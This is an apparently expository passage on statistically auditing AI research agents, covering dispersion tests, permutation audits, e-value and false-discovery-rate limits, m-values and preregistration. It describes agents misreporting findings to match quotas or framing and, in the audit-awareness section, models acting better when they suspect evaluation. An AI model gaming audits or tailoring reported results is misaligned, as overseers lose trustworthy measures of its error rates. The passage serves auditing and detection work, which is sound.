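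Suppose an agent reports 5, 5, 4, 5, 6, 5, 5, 4, 5, 5, 6 and 5 findings over twelve weeks. The mean is 5, and four counts differ from it by one, so *D* is 4/5, or 0.8, compared with about 11 expected by chance. The lower-tail probability is about 0.00002. The chi-squared distribution is only approximate for counts this small, but an exact calculation that holds the total at 60 gives about 0.00004.

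This result rejects the hypothesis that the counts are independent and Poisson-distributed with a constant rate. The agent may still be honest, because a cap of about five reports a week would produce the same record.

With twelve weeks of data, a test can reliably detect only extreme evenness. If an agent's counts had half the Poisson variance, a test at the 5% level would detect this roughly 40% of the time after twelve weeks and 97% of the time after a year.

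### Mendel's peas

The best-known use of the lower tail is an analysis of Gregor Mendel's experiments on inheritance in peas. Mendel's theory predicted fixed ratios, such as three round seeds to one wrinkled. In *Has Mendel's Work Been Rediscovered?*, Fisher (1936) calculated how far each set of counts was from its predicted ratio and added up the results. The expected total was about 84, but the actual total was 41.6. Pires and Branco (2010) explain in *A Statistical Model to Explain the Mendel–Fisher Controversy* that agreement at least this close would occur about seven times in 100,000 if the theory were true and every experiment were independent.

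Most groups of experiments were not remarkable by themselves. The statistician Richard Gill, quoted in *Who ya gonna call for statistical Fraudbusting?* (2014), says Fisher's method uses the left tail and combines independent experiments. An auditor can apply this method to an agent by adding up the *D* values and the degrees of freedom from several separate periods.

Fisher also found a case where Mendel's expectation was slightly wrong. To learn whether a plant with a dominant trait also carried the recessive one, Mendel grew ten of its offspring. A carrier has a 0.75^10 chance, or 5.6%, of producing ten offspring that all show the dominant trait, and Mendel would have classified such a plant as pure. He should therefore have counted about 222 of 600 plants as pure, but his theory predicted 200 without this correction, and he reported 201. Fisher calculated that chance would offset the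 error this well once in 29 trials. The counts from a later experiment, in which Mendel probably used the same method, also matched the uncorrected ratio, and the chance of such a match across both sets of plants was 1 in 444. This case is closer to the worry about AI agents than the overall fit is, because the data matched the expected answer instead of the correct one.

Fisher thought Mendel might have been "deceived by some assistant who knew too well what was expected". He reasoned that people who invent data underestimate how often large chance deviations occur, so their numbers fit too well.

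Pires and Branco propose a milder explanation. Suppose Mendel repeated an experiment whenever its result fitted poorly, and published the better of the two attempts. If he did this whenever the p-value was below about 0.2, or for about one experiment in five, a fit at least as close as his would occur about a third of the time. Mendel did repeat one poorly fitting experiment, although he published both results, and he mentioned other experiments without giving their data. The model shows that selection among real results can produce an improbably good fit without invented data, but Pires and Branco don't claim that this is what happened.

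Pea geneticists still disagree about whether Mendel's data fit his predictions too well to be chance, almost ninety years after the probability of such a fit was put at seven in 100,000. Sussmilch, Ross and Reid (2022), in *Mendel*, describe analyses by Weeden and by Ellis and colleagues. Weeden compared Mendel's data with later pea experiments, which did not fit their predictions unusually well, so the biology of peas cannot explain Mendel's close fit. He favoured biased classification of ambiguous plants or falsification by an assistant as the explanation. Ellis and colleagues found nothing remarkable in the data. When they corrected the expected ratio for misclassified carriers and divided the totals into 27 comparisons, the average deviation was close to what chance predicts.

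### Results that are too alike

Mendel's data were too close to a prediction, but data can also be too close to each other. In *Just post it*, Simonsohn (2012) examined psychology experiments by Lawrence Sanna and colleagues, including one that measured how much hot sauce people served to a stranger. The averages for three groups ranged from about 40 to 86 grams, but their standard deviations were 24.6, 25.1 and 25.7. With 15 people in each group, random sampling should have made the standard deviations differ more, even if the true values were identical. Simonsohn simulated the experiment 100,000 times on that assumption, and only 1.3% of the simulations gave standard deviations this similar. For the three experiments in Sanna's paper together, the proportion was 15 in 100,000.

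Because Simonsohn had chosen the test after noticing the pattern, he also applied it to other papers by Sanna and to papers by other authors in a recent journal issue. All 17 sets of conditions from Sanna's papers fell below a given level of variation, compared with four of 39 from the other authors. This comparison matters more than the simulated probability because it shows how often ordinary published work would also be flagged. Simonsohn then obtained the raw data, which ruled out reporting errors and unusual distributions as explanations.

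He used similar methods on the work of Dirk Smeesters, whose group averages were too alike. Institutions investigated both researchers, and both resigned.

Simonsohn's later post *Fake Data* (2014) explains why he considers fabrication certain in these cases but not in Mendel's. Mendel had a reason to want results close to 3:1, so he could have reached them by repeating experiments or discarding plants. Smeesters needed some groups to score higher than others, but gained nothing from having groups within each set score almost the same. Selecting favourable results wouldn't have produced that similarity. Smeesters said he had dropped extreme observations, but that would have made the averages look more different relative to the remaining variation.

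The same reasoning can help an auditor of AI agents. Selection or a quota could explain counts that cluster around a number the instructions reward. Neither is a good explanation for evenness that serves no goal, such as nearly identical standard deviations in unrelated experiments. Evenness of that kind makes it more likely that the numbers were generated rather than measured, like those from the script that added random noise to a fixed success rate of 0.85.

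Bernie Madoff's investment fraud shows why the benchmark matters. Madoff said he bought shares in large American companies and used options to limit gains and losses. In *Mr. Madoff's Amazing Returns*, Bernard and Boyle (2009) compared 215 months of returns from Fairfield Sentry, a fund that invested through him, with simulated returns from that strategy, based on historical prices.

| December 1990 to October 2008 | Average annual return | Annual standard deviation |
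|---|---|---|
| Fairfield Sentry, as reported | 10.59% | 2.45% |
| Simulated strategy | 11.68% | 10.72% |
| S&P 500 index | 9.64% | 14.28% |

Madoff's average return was plausible, but the variance was about a twentieth of what his strategy would have produced. With more realistic option prices, the simulated return was also about five points lower. His returns were suspicious because the strategy he described could not have produced such smooth ones, whereas a savings account's returns are even smoother and raise no suspicion. Institutional Investor's *Madoff Tops Charts; Skeptics Ask How* pointed out in 2001, seven years before the fraud collapsed, that a public fund with a similar strategy had been far more volatile.

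An auditor needs to know how much an agent's output should vary given the work it claims to do. Twelve nearly equal output counts are unremarkable if the agent fills in a form with five slots, but much harder to explain if it says it is searching unfamiliar programs for rare faults.

### Tests on published significance

A related test uses the significance of results instead of their number. *An exploratory test for an excess of significant findings* (Ioannidis and Trikalinos, 2007) introduced the test for excess significance, which compares the number of significant studies with the number expected from their power. An excess could come from unpublished failures, selective analysis or invented data, and the test does not distinguish between these.

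Suppose an agent reports 20 experiments, all significant, and each had an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (80% power). Even if every effect were real, the expected number of significant results would be only 16, and the chance of getting 20 would be 0.8^20, or about 1.2%. If some of the hypotheses were false, the chance would be lower still. But this probability depends heavily on the assumed power. At 95% power, all 20 results would be significant about 36% of the time. Power depends on the true effect size, which the analyst usually has to estimate from the same results that are under suspicion.

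*The Test of Insufficient Variance (TIVA)* (Schimmack, 2014) describes a test that does not require estimating power. The test converts each p-value into a *z-score*, which measures how many standard errors a result lies from zero. If researchers repeated the same study many times and reported every result, the z-scores would have a variance of 1. Differences in sample size or true effect would raise the variance above 1. Hiding non-significant results removes the lowest z-scores and reduces the variance. With 50% power, for instance, it falls to 0.36.

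For *k* independent z-scores, the test multiplies their variance by *k* − 1 and compares the product with the lower tail of a chi-squared distribution with *k* − 1 degrees of freedom. Schimmack applied it to ten experiments in which Daryl Bem claimed to find evidence of precognition. Their z-scores had a variance of 0.19, so the statistic was about 1.7 with 9 degrees of freedom. Unbiased studies would produce a variance that low in about one in 200 sets of ten.

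The test is suited to detecting p-hacking in which an agent analyses noise until one result passes the 5% threshold and then reports it. Most such results barely pass, so their z-scores have a variance of about 0.12. Testing ten of them would typically give a lower-tail probability below 0.001.

However, the test can easily miss bias. In a comment on Schimmack's post, the statistician Jerry Brunner models each z-score as a true value plus random error. The variances of the two add up, so real differences between studies can offset the missing variation. The test is also unlikely to detect bias when power is high, because few results are then non-significant and hiding them barely changes the variance. A high variance is therefore weak evidence that an agent reported everything.

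### The dispute over selected papers

Gregory Francis, a psychologist, has applied the test for excess significance to many individual articles. In *Replication, statistical consistency, and publication bias* (2013), he argues that a lack of null findings can show that researchers either suppressed them or used questionable methods to avoid them. In a comment published the same year, Richard Morey objected that publication bias is a property of the research process and exists almost everywhere, so testing for it in a single set of experiments is unnecessary.

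*P-Hacking Preregistered Studies Can Be Detected*, a post on Schimmack's website, discusses a different problem, which Simonsohn raised. If a critic tests many papers but publishes only the alarming results, too many of the published critiques will be false alarms. The critic is then selecting significant results, the practice the test is supposed to expose.

The post defends Francis's 2024 critique of seven preregistered experiments on how people estimate quantities. All seven produced a significant result, which Francis considered unlikely without bias (p = 0.011). The researchers replied that they had reported every preregistered study and had replicated one with a larger sample. They also cited Simonsohn's objection. The post argues that selective publication does not invalidate any particular p-value and affects only what readers can infer about how common bias is. It also reports that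 the test of insufficient variance gives p = 0.002 for the same experiments.

The first part of this answer overstates the critic's case. Someone who tests 100 unbiased papers should expect about one p-value as low as 0.011, and a reader who sees only that paper cannot correct for the other 99. The second result helps somewhat, but the two tests are not independent because both use the same seven results.

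A better reply is to test every eligible paper. Francis did this for multi-study articles in *Psychological Science* from 2009 to 2012, and about 82% showed an excess of significant results. Selective targeting can't explain a share that high. The figure may not apply to preregistered work, though, and the post says nobody knows how common bias is there.

Morey's objection is weaker for AI agents. Readers may already assume that most journals favour positive results, but they can't assume that a given agent does, because Liu's agents differed widely. Simonsohn's objection applies fully. A company that investigates the steadiest of 500 agents should compare its *D* with the lowest value expected among 500 honest agents. Testing each agent at the 5% level would flag about 25 of 500 honest agents, even if all the test's assumptions held.

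### Why AI agents need a different benchmark

The assumptions are less likely to hold for AI agents than for human researchers. Runs of the same model are not independent, because they tend to share analytical choices. If every pair of Poisson counts has a correlation of *r*, the average of the dispersion statistic *D* falls from *n* − 1 to (*n* − 1)(1 − *r*). For twelve counts with a correlation of 0.5, *D* would average 5.5 instead of 11, even with no quota. The test of insufficient variance has the same problem, because ten copies of an agent that analyse the same data will produce similar z-scores even if they report every result.

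Dependence can also increase the variation. An agent that finds one fault may look for similar ones nearby, which produces bursts and makes *D* larger. An auditor should therefore estimate normal variation from comparable runs, as Simonsohn did with other authors' papers, rather than from the Poisson formula.

A limited budget can also make counts more even than the Poisson model predicts. A Poisson count has no upper limit, but an agent that examines six programs a week and files at most one report on each can't file more than six. If it has a five in six chance of reporting a fault in each program, it will average five reports a week, with a variance of 0.83 instead of the Poisson model's 5. Given a total of 60 reports over twelve weeks, counts at least as even as those in the first example would occur about 8% of the time, so a record that seemed almost impossible under the Poisson model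 is fairly ordinary for this agent. The auditor therefore needs to know how many cases the agent examined before choosing a model.

The amount there is to find also varies from one week's programs to the next. For an agent that responds to its material, the variance of the counts is the usual Poisson variance plus the variance of the expected count. This extra variation can offset the effect of a soft quota and make *D* look normal.

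### Comparing counts with opportunity

The index of dispersion does not use the order of the counts, so it can't show whether the high counts came from the material with the most to find. Suppose two agents each examine eight batches of code, and the auditor knows how many faults each batch contains.

| Faults in the batch | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
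| Reports from agent E | 3 | 1 | 6 | 2 | 7 | 4 | 9 | 8 |
| Reports from agent F | 8 | 3 | 7 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 2 | 9 |

The agents filed the same eight counts in a different order, so *D* is 12 for both. With 7 degrees of freedom, that is slightly more variation than expected, and a test for too little variation raises no alarm about either agent. A regression of reports on faults separates them:

expected reports = *α* + *β* × faults

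Here *α* is the number of reports the agent files when there is nothing to find, and *β* is the number it adds for each extra fault. For agent E, the fitted *α* is 1.9 and *β* is 0.44. For agent F, *α* is 4.9 and *β* is only 0.01, so F files about five reports on average however many faults the batch contains.

With eight batches, the margin of error on each slope is about 0.34, assuming the counts are independent and have Poisson variance. E's slope is probably above zero, but F's could be anywhere from zero to 0.35 reports per fault. More batches would narrow this range, as would a larger gap between the batches with the fewest and most faults.

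The regression needs a measure of opportunity that does not come from the agent. The number of faults is ideal but rarely known, and a substitute such as the number of changed lines contains errors. Random errors in the measure flatten the slope. If half the variation in the substitute is noise, the estimated slope will be about half the true one, and an agent that responds to its material may appear not to. A limit on the number of reports also flattens the slope, so the auditor should include the agent's budget in the regression or hold it constant.

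### How reliable an alarm is

Suppose 10% of agents have counts that depend on task framing and not on the material, and a test flags 80% of these agents and 5% of the others. Among 1,000 agents, the test will flag 80 of the 100 driven by framing and 45 of the remaining 900. Of the 125 flagged agents, 45 (36%) are false alarms.

The share of flagged agents that are true cases depends on the proportion of all agents driven by framing. The share is about 25% if that proportion is 2%, and about 94% if it is 50%. Nobody has measured the proportion for deployed research agents.

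The 5% false-alarm rate may also be too low, because it counts only false alarms that arise by chance. If legitimate budget limits raise the rate to 20%, the test will flag 180 of the 900 other agents, and only 31% of its alarms will be correct. An auditor can estimate the real rate by running the test on agents whose findings people have already checked.

Repeated monitoring increases the number of false positives. An auditor who tests each agent every month and investigates any agent flagged at least once will flag 46% of the honest ones within a year, if the monthly results are independent. Nearly all the agents driven by framing will also be flagged, but only about one flagged agent in five will be a true case. The auditor could avoid this by setting a stricter monthly threshold, but would then miss more true cases each month.

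An honest agent with a weekly cap will fail the same dispersion test every time, so a second test should change something that an honest explanation depends on, such as the agent's budget or the amount there is to find. Repeating the same test would help if false alarms were purely due to chance. With the original figures, 64 of the 100 agents driven by framing would then fail both tests, along with two or three of the 900 others, so about 97% of the agents flagged twice would be true cases.

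## Audits and error limits built on known base rates

Tests for too little variation use only an agent's counts, so an honest record with a weekly cap can look the same as an invented one. An auditor who controls the material can change how much there is to find and check whether the number of findings changes too. This audit requires cases with a known base rate, and the surest way to know the rate is to build the cases.

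### How to run an audit

Suppose a hospital group wants to audit an agent that searches patient records for predictors of readmission. The auditor starts by making null cases, usually by *permutation*, or shuffling values. Shuffling the readmission column of a real table gives each patient another patient's outcome. Age, diagnosis and medication keep their real relationships with one another, but they can predict readmission only by chance.

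Shuffling every column separately is simpler, but it can produce impossible records, such as pregnant men or newborns with thirty years of prescriptions. An agent that notices them may decide that the file is corrupt and report nothing, which would make it seem more reliable than it is on believable noise. Shuffling only the outcome avoids most of these records. In monthly data, a simple shuffle also removes slow trends, which are a common source of false correlations, so the auditor can move blocks of consecutive months instead of single values.

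Permutation removes misleading correlations along with meaningful ones. Patients who take a certain drug may return to hospital more often because they were sicker to begin with. An agent that blames the drug draws a false causal conclusion from a real correlation, and a test on shuffled data cannot reveal this error. The auditor should therefore add simulated tables in which severity of illness affects both prescriptions and readmission, but the drug has no effect.

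In other copies of the table, the auditor plants findings at several known densities, such as one, three or six predictors per table. Planted findings can be easier to detect than real ones because auditors tend to choose large, simple effects. Using real material reduces this problem. To create effects of known size in a task where language models compare two days of a person's food diary, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, resampled real pairs of days so that the second day had fewer calories in 55% of pairs, then 60%, and so on up to 95%. In software, an auditor can reintroduce old bugs that developers have fixed, although a model may remember the fixes from its training data. If the planted findings are still too easy to detect, the audit will overstate the detection rate, so the auditor should vary their strength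 and report a separate rate for each level.

A colleague who takes no further part then gives the tables neutral names, mixes them up and keeps the key. The agent and the people who grade its reports should not know which tables are empty.

The agent analyses every table with its usual pipeline, including any step that selects results. If it normally tries 20 models and reports the best one, an audit of single models would miss most of its false positives. The auditor then repeats the runs with different instructions, such as neutral wording, a sentence that predicts discoveries, and a quota. One sentence about a 5% threshold nearly eliminated false positives among Liu's commercial agents, so a rate measured with one set of instructions may not apply to another.

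Suppose the auditor uses 60 null tables and 20 tables at each of the other densities. The average number of findings per table might look like this for three agents:

| Planted effects per table | 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent G | 0.2 | 1.0 | 2.6 | 5.0 |
| Agent H | 2.8 | 3.0 | 3.1 | 3.0 |
| Agent J | 0.2 | 1.0 | 2.6 | 2.7 |

Agent G reports 0.8 more findings for each additional planted effect, while agent H reports nearly the same number regardless of how many are planted. Agent J matches G up to three effects and then levels off, which suggests a cap or a limited budget. An auditor who tested only the two highest densities would see a nearly flat line for J and might mistake it for an agent like H.

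These averages do not give the error rates. Agent G's 0.2 findings per null table add up to 12 findings. Its false-positive rate would be 20% if they came from 12 tables with one each, but 5% if they came from three tables with four each. The auditor also has to match each finding with the key, because an agent could report six effects in a table with six planted ones and get all of them wrong.

### How many null cases an audit needs

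If an agent reports nothing in 59 independent null cases, the auditor can be 95% confident that its false-positive rate is below 5%. An agent with a rate of exactly 5% has a 95% chance of reporting nothing in one null case, so its chance of reporting nothing in all 59 is 0.95^59, or 4.8%. An agent with a higher rate is even less likely to do so. To be equally confident that the rate is below 1%, the auditor needs 299 null cases without a finding.

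This rule fails many good agents. An agent with a true false-positive rate of 1% has only a 55% chance of getting through 59 null cases without a false positive. Allowing one false positive in 93 cases gives the same confidence and raises this agent's chance of passing to 76%. The auditor must choose the number of cases in advance, because adding null cases until the record looks good enough would be a form of p-hacking.

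The cases must also be independent. If an auditor runs the agent 59 times on one shuffled table, the same accidental pattern may mislead it each time. If the correlation between runs is only 0.1, 59 runs provide about as much information as nine independent cases.

A full set of null cases for each of four wordings would take 236 runs and cost about $400 at the $1.68 per run that Miao and colleagues paid in their persona experiment. For many research agents, the main expense is therefore likely to be the auditor's time.

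Measuring the detection rate also requires planted cases. If an agent detects 48 of 60 planted effects, its measured rate is 80%, with a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. That estimate is precise enough to tell a good agent from a poor one but not to rank two good ones.

### When the agent recognises the audit

An agent that recognises an audit may behave better than usual. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before release, warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that help people oversee AI systems are weakening. In 96% of the runs of one such test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report by 凤凰网科技 on AISI's findings.

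An agent's suspicion that it is being tested may not, by itself, affect its results much. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied how OpenAI's agents respond to warnings and restrictions during long tasks. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation did not significantly change its success rate, but telling it what the evaluation measured did. Correct and incorrect descriptions shifted the rate substantially in opposite directions. All six models also did worse in the evaluations than in comparable real work, so a test can make an agent look worse than it is.

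A small experiment suggests that newer models may respond more strongly to signs that they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude models a task with a tempting shortcut. When the instructions also said that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the share of runs in which Fable 5.2 took the shortcut fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the results very tentative, and the added line came close to revealing the purpose of the test. But if a research agent's false positives fell by the same factor in an audit, a true rate of 25% would appear as about 5%.

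Auditors should therefore conceal both what they are measuring and which cases are null. The safest method is to mix null and planted cases into the agent's ordinary work queue, with the usual format and instructions. Where that is impossible, auditors can imitate the usual setting. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a tool that simulates realistic deployment for this reason.

The auditor can also measure how much recognizing the audit's purpose affects the false-positive rate by telling the agent in some runs that the audit counts false positives. If the rate stays the same, recognition probably has little effect. If the rate drops sharply, the auditor should distrust a low rate from any run where the agent may have guessed the purpose.

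### Limiting false positives as evidence accumulates

An audit measures error rates but does not reduce them. Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, built a limit on false positives into the agent's procedure. Their system, POPPER, takes a hypothesis in ordinary language, such as "Gene ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2" (a protein that immune cells use to signal one another). It then runs a series of tests and can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough.

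In each round, one agent proposes a test of a claim that should be false if the gene has no such role. This agent can see the names of the tables and columns but not the data, so it cannot choose a test based on how promising the result looks. A language model then checks that the test is relevant to the hypothesis. A second agent writes and runs code that produces a p-value.

POPPER cannot simply stop at the first p-value below 5%, because an agent that keeps testing will eventually get one by chance. It therefore converts each p-value into an *e-value*, a measure of evidence whose average is at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true:

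*e* = *κ* × *p*^(*κ* − 1)

Here *κ* is a number between 0 and 1, fixed in advance. If *κ* is 0.5, the formula becomes *e* = 0.5/√*p*. A p-value of 1 gives an e-value of 0.5, a p-value of 0.25 gives 1, and a p-value of 0.01 gives 5. When the null hypothesis is true, a valid p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the average of 0.5/√*p* over that range is 1.

An e-value works like the return on a bet against the null hypothesis. The agent starts with one dollar and stakes everything in each round, so its total in dollars is the product of all the e-values so far. If the null hypothesis is true, the average final total is at most one dollar, whatever rule the agent uses to decide when to stop. At most one agent in ten can then end with ten dollars or more, because otherwise the average would exceed one dollar. For a false-positive limit of *α*, POPPER accepts the hypothesis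 once the product reaches 1/*α*, which is 10 for a limit of 10%.

Huang and colleagues give the p-values for the ZAP70 hypothesis. With *κ* = 0.5, the calculation runs as follows:

| Round | What the test looked for | p-value | e-value | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Physical contact between the ZAP70 protein and proteins in the interleukin-2 pathway | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | Matching activity of ZAP70 and the pathway's genes across tissues | 0.0088 | 5.33 | 2.67 |
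| 3 | Effects on the pathway of variants that change ZAP70's activity | None (the test failed) | 0.5 | 1.33 |
| 4 | Immune traits in people with rare ZAP70 variants | 0.00047 | 23.06 | 30.7 |

The product passed 10 in the fourth round, so POPPER stopped and accepted the hypothesis. The published product is 30.78. Apart from rounding, this matches the calculation only if the failed test counts as a p-value of 1. Leaving that test out would double the product to about 61. Counting it is more cautious, and either result is well above 10.

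The unsuccessful tests made the standard stricter. A single test would have needed a p-value of 0.0025 to reach 10, but after three results of *p* = 1, the next test would have needed about 0.00004. An agent that reported only its fourth test would have shown readers *p* = 0.00047 and hidden the other tests.

### How well POPPER kept to its limit

Huang and colleagues measured false positives against a limit of 10%. They permuted the columns of each dataset to create null cases, which they compared with the originals. One set of tasks came from DiscoveryBench, a collection of hypotheses from published research in six fields, including sociology, biology and economics. Another set involved identifying which genes regulate interleukin-2.

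| | False positives, DiscoveryBench | Detection, DiscoveryBench | False positives, interleukin-2 | Detection, interleukin-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPPER | 10.3% | 63.8% | 8.2% | 58.0% |
| OpenAI's o1 writing its own analysis code | 24.8% | 41.9% | 1.3% | 25.0% |
| POPPER with Fisher's method instead of e-values | 31.1% | 74.1% | 26.4% | 80.0% |
| POPPER without the relevance check | 13.4% | 61.0% | 34.0% | 89.7% |

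On DiscoveryBench, POPPER had a Youden's index of 0.54, compared with 0.17 for the o1 baseline. POPPER had fewer false positives and detected more real effects, so its advantage did not come from caution alone. On the interleukin-2 tasks, the baseline had very few false positives but detected only a quarter of the real effects. The baseline was too lenient on DiscoveryBench and too strict on the interleukin-2 tasks, which is a reason to audit an agent on the kind of material it will handle.

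Fisher's method, a traditional way to combine p-values, assumes that the tests are independent and does not account for an agent that decides when to stop. Using Fisher's method instead of the e-values roughly tripled the false positives on the same data with the same kinds of test.

The relevance check matters because the mathematical guarantee holds only if every test is a fair test of the hypothesis. If a gene has no effect on interleukin-2 but does affect something else, a test of that other effect can give a tiny p-value that is correct but irrelevant. The check is imperfect. It rated 85% of a sample of proposed tests as strongly relevant, while human raters accepted 77%. The researchers attributed 36% of POPPER's failures to misread p-values, 28% to weak tests, 17% to irrelevant tests and under 1% to invented results.

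The main results come from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model from 2024. With the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku, the framework failed to limit false positives, which reached 23% on DiscoveryBench and 78% on the interleukin-2 tasks. Current models may do better, but these results show that e-values limit errors only when the p-values that go into them are valid.

Fa and Culjak identify another weakness, which is that POPPER works entirely with existing databases. In one of its false positives, it took a genetic association in one type of white blood cell as evidence that a gene regulated the outcome. Permuted data contain no such associations, so the 10.3% covers only errors caused by noise and excludes those caused by real but misleading correlations.

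### Limiting the share of false discoveries

An agent that proposes its own hypotheses needs a limit on its false discovery rate, the share of accepted hypotheses that are false. A limit on false positives is not enough when the agent tests many hypotheses and few are true. With POPPER's error rates on DiscoveryBench, about 14% of accepted hypotheses would be false if half of all hypotheses were true, and 75% would be false if one in 20 were true.

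*Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents such a limit for agents that search for patterns in the behaviour of other AI models. The Google DeepMind researchers asked agents, for example, which dishes a model writes longer recipes for in French than in English, or when an image generator draws too many cats of one colour. An agent can easily find a few striking examples and report them as a pattern.

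Nobody has a complete list of a model's true patterns, but the model can always be queried again, so the researchers tested every reported pattern with 100 new queries. They estimated the false discovery rate from how well the patterns held up. They tried five methods that relied on the agent's own judgement, from asking the model about itself to using an investigator that kept a research log. These methods had false discovery rates from 0.4 to 0.95.

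The researchers then added a filter. The agent uses half of its queries to look for patterns and the other half to test them, and each pattern gets an e-value. If the agent may report up to *K* patterns and the target false discovery rate is *α*, the filter sorts the e-values from largest to smallest. It keeps the top *k*, where *k* is the largest number for which the *k*th e-value is at least:

*K* / (*α* × *k*)

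Suppose *K* is 20, *α* is 10%, and an agent tests eight patterns, with e-values of 250, 120, 70, 30, 9, 2, 0.6 and 0.3. The thresholds for the top four are 200, 100, 67 and 50. The third e-value is the last to meet its threshold, so the filter keeps the top three patterns. The guarantee holds even if the patterns overlap, which is useful because agents often test several versions of one idea.

The filter brought the average false discovery rate close to the 10% target, but the rate was higher on some tasks, perhaps because some of the agents' hypotheses were too vague to test properly. The filter also reduced the number of true discoveries by 36% on average. This may be partly because testing used half of the queries, which left fewer for the search.

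Whether the loss is acceptable depends on how long each check takes and how much harm a missed pattern could do. Suppose an unfiltered agent reports 100 patterns, of which 30 are true. If filtering removes 36% of the true patterns and the false discovery rate is 10%, about 19 true patterns and two false ones would remain. The user would lose 11 true patterns and avoid checking 68 false ones. That is worthwhile if each check takes a day, but not if a check takes a second and a missed pattern could be dangerous.

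### How DISCO recovers some of the lost findings

Part of the loss occurs because the filter uses the maximum number of patterns, not the number the agent tested, which was eight in the example. With *K* = 8, the thresholds for the top four fall to 80, 40, 27 and 20. The fourth pattern's e-value of 30 now passes, so the filter keeps four patterns instead of three.

Simply replacing the maximum with the actual number would break the guarantee. An agent could stop proposing patterns as soon as it got a lucky result, and the small number of tests would make that result easier to accept. DISCO, the method that Madras and colleagues propose, prevents this by restricting what the agent can see and do. When the agent chooses which pattern to test next, it can see only a broad band for each earlier pattern's e-value, not the value itself or the target model's answers. It must also stop testing a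 pattern once the e-value reaches a ceiling (50 in the main experiments) or after a fixed number of rounds (three in those experiments).

These restrictions don't remove the problem completely, because a null pattern can still reach the ceiling by luck. Before a run starts, the false discovery rate is therefore at most:

*α* × *v* + *K* × *h*

Here *v* is the average final e-value of a null pattern that stays below the ceiling, *h* is the chance that a null pattern reaches the ceiling, and *K* is the maximum number of patterns. If *v* depends on the number of rounds, the formula uses its highest value. With typical settings and an *α* of 5%, the bound ranges from 4.6% to 11%, so a user who wants a firm 5% limit may have to set *α* lower. Madras and colleagues also derive a second, often tighter bound from the results of a particular run. They expect it to hold about 97% of the time in their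 experiments.

With a 10% target for the false discovery rate, DISCO found more true patterns on average than the other methods with the same guarantee, and its measured rate stayed within the limit. The results apply to the kinds of prompts the agent used, and some patterns may disappear with different prompts.

DISCO suits AI models because they can supply fresh answers indefinitely. A hospital's records are limited, and an agent that tests a second hypothesis on the same patients is reusing evidence that influenced its choice of hypothesis. To apply DISCO to hospital records, an analyst would have to hold back batches of records and release them as the agent asked for them, which limits the number of tests.

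### Comparing a result with the analyses not reported

Error limits like these apply to findings that an agent produces under the auditor's rules. For a finding that someone has already published, an auditor can calculate the m-value that Miao and colleagues propose. If *t* is the reported result and *T* is the result of an analysis drawn at random from the defensible analyses of the same data, then:

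*m* = 2 × the smaller of P(*T* ≤ *t*) and P(*T* ≥ *t*)

An m-value compares a reported result with the results that other analyses of the same data could give, whereas a p-value compares it with what the same analysis could give on new data. If an agent runs 100 analyses and reports the one with the largest positive effect, the m-value will be about 0.02, compared with close to 1 for a result from the middle of the range.

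Nobody can list every defensible analysis, so the researchers estimate the set with a method called *Agentic Bootstrap*. A language model writes personas for and against the hypothesis, plus a neutral one, and several agents work under each persona. The system logs every analysis they try, repairs errors and removes analyses that fail a methodological review. For the question of whether immigration reduces support for welfare, 4,392 of more than 6,000 analyses remained, at a cost of about $100. The middle 95% had z-scores from −5.3 to 2.9, so defensible analyses of these data can produce either strongly negative or clearly positive effects.

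Miao and colleagues then calculated m-values for 897 analyses by the human teams that had studied the question. If the teams had drawn their analyses at random from the agents' set, 5% would have had an m-value below 0.05. The actual share was 13.5% overall and 40% among the statistically significant results. Significant results tend to be extreme in any set, but the share among the agents' own significant analyses was only 16.7%.

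The researchers see this as a sign of substantial selective reporting. It could also mean that human analysts use sound methods that the agents rarely consider, since about 20% of the human analyses used methods absent from the agents' set. A reference set from Codex gave very similar m-values (rank correlation 0.93), but two AI agents may overlook the same methods.

A small m-value is therefore a reason to ask why the analyst chose that analysis, though the choice may be justified. A large m-value does not show that the result is true, because all the usual analyses may share a flaw. The measure is most useful across many reports by one agent. If far more than 5% of the agent's m-values are below 0.05, the agent is probably choosing extreme results, even if each report looks reasonable.

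### Preregistering for a model that does not exist yet

Preregistration, or committing to an analysis before seeing the data, gives little protection when the data come from a language model, because the researcher can secretly try many prompts on the model before registering one. Thomas and colleagues suggest registering the prompt, settings, analysis and rules for which models are eligible, then using the first eligible model that a company releases afterwards, so that the researcher can't tune the prompt to that model before registering.

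The researchers tested the idea on two tasks with known answers. In one, models judged whether peer reviews from 2020 were AI-generated, and the researchers assumed that none were. In the other, models judged which of two days in a food diary had fewer calories, and the later day should have had fewer about half the time. The researchers tried 11 combinations of prompt and settings on models from four companies. A combination counted as a successful hack if it led a model to label at least 3% of the reviews as AI-generated, or to choose the later day in at least 53% of pairs.

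Most hacks did not work on the next model. The protocol would have blocked 17 of 23 (73.9%) in the review task and 32 of 44 (72.7%) in the diary task. Thomas and colleagues also preregistered their own test, in which six of the seven combinations that had hacked the last model before registration failed on the next one.

The diary result is weaker evidence than it seems. With 100 pairs, a model that guessed at random would reach 53% about three times in ten. In the published results, 44 of the 184 valid pairings of a model and a combination (24%) reached 53%. A hack carried over to the next model 27% of the time, so a successful combination was hardly more likely than any other to succeed on the next model. Most of these hacks were probably luck, which any fresh test would expose. In the review task, hacks carried over 26% of the time, compared with about 12% for all combinations, so some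 prompts there had a lasting effect and the protocol would not have stopped them all.

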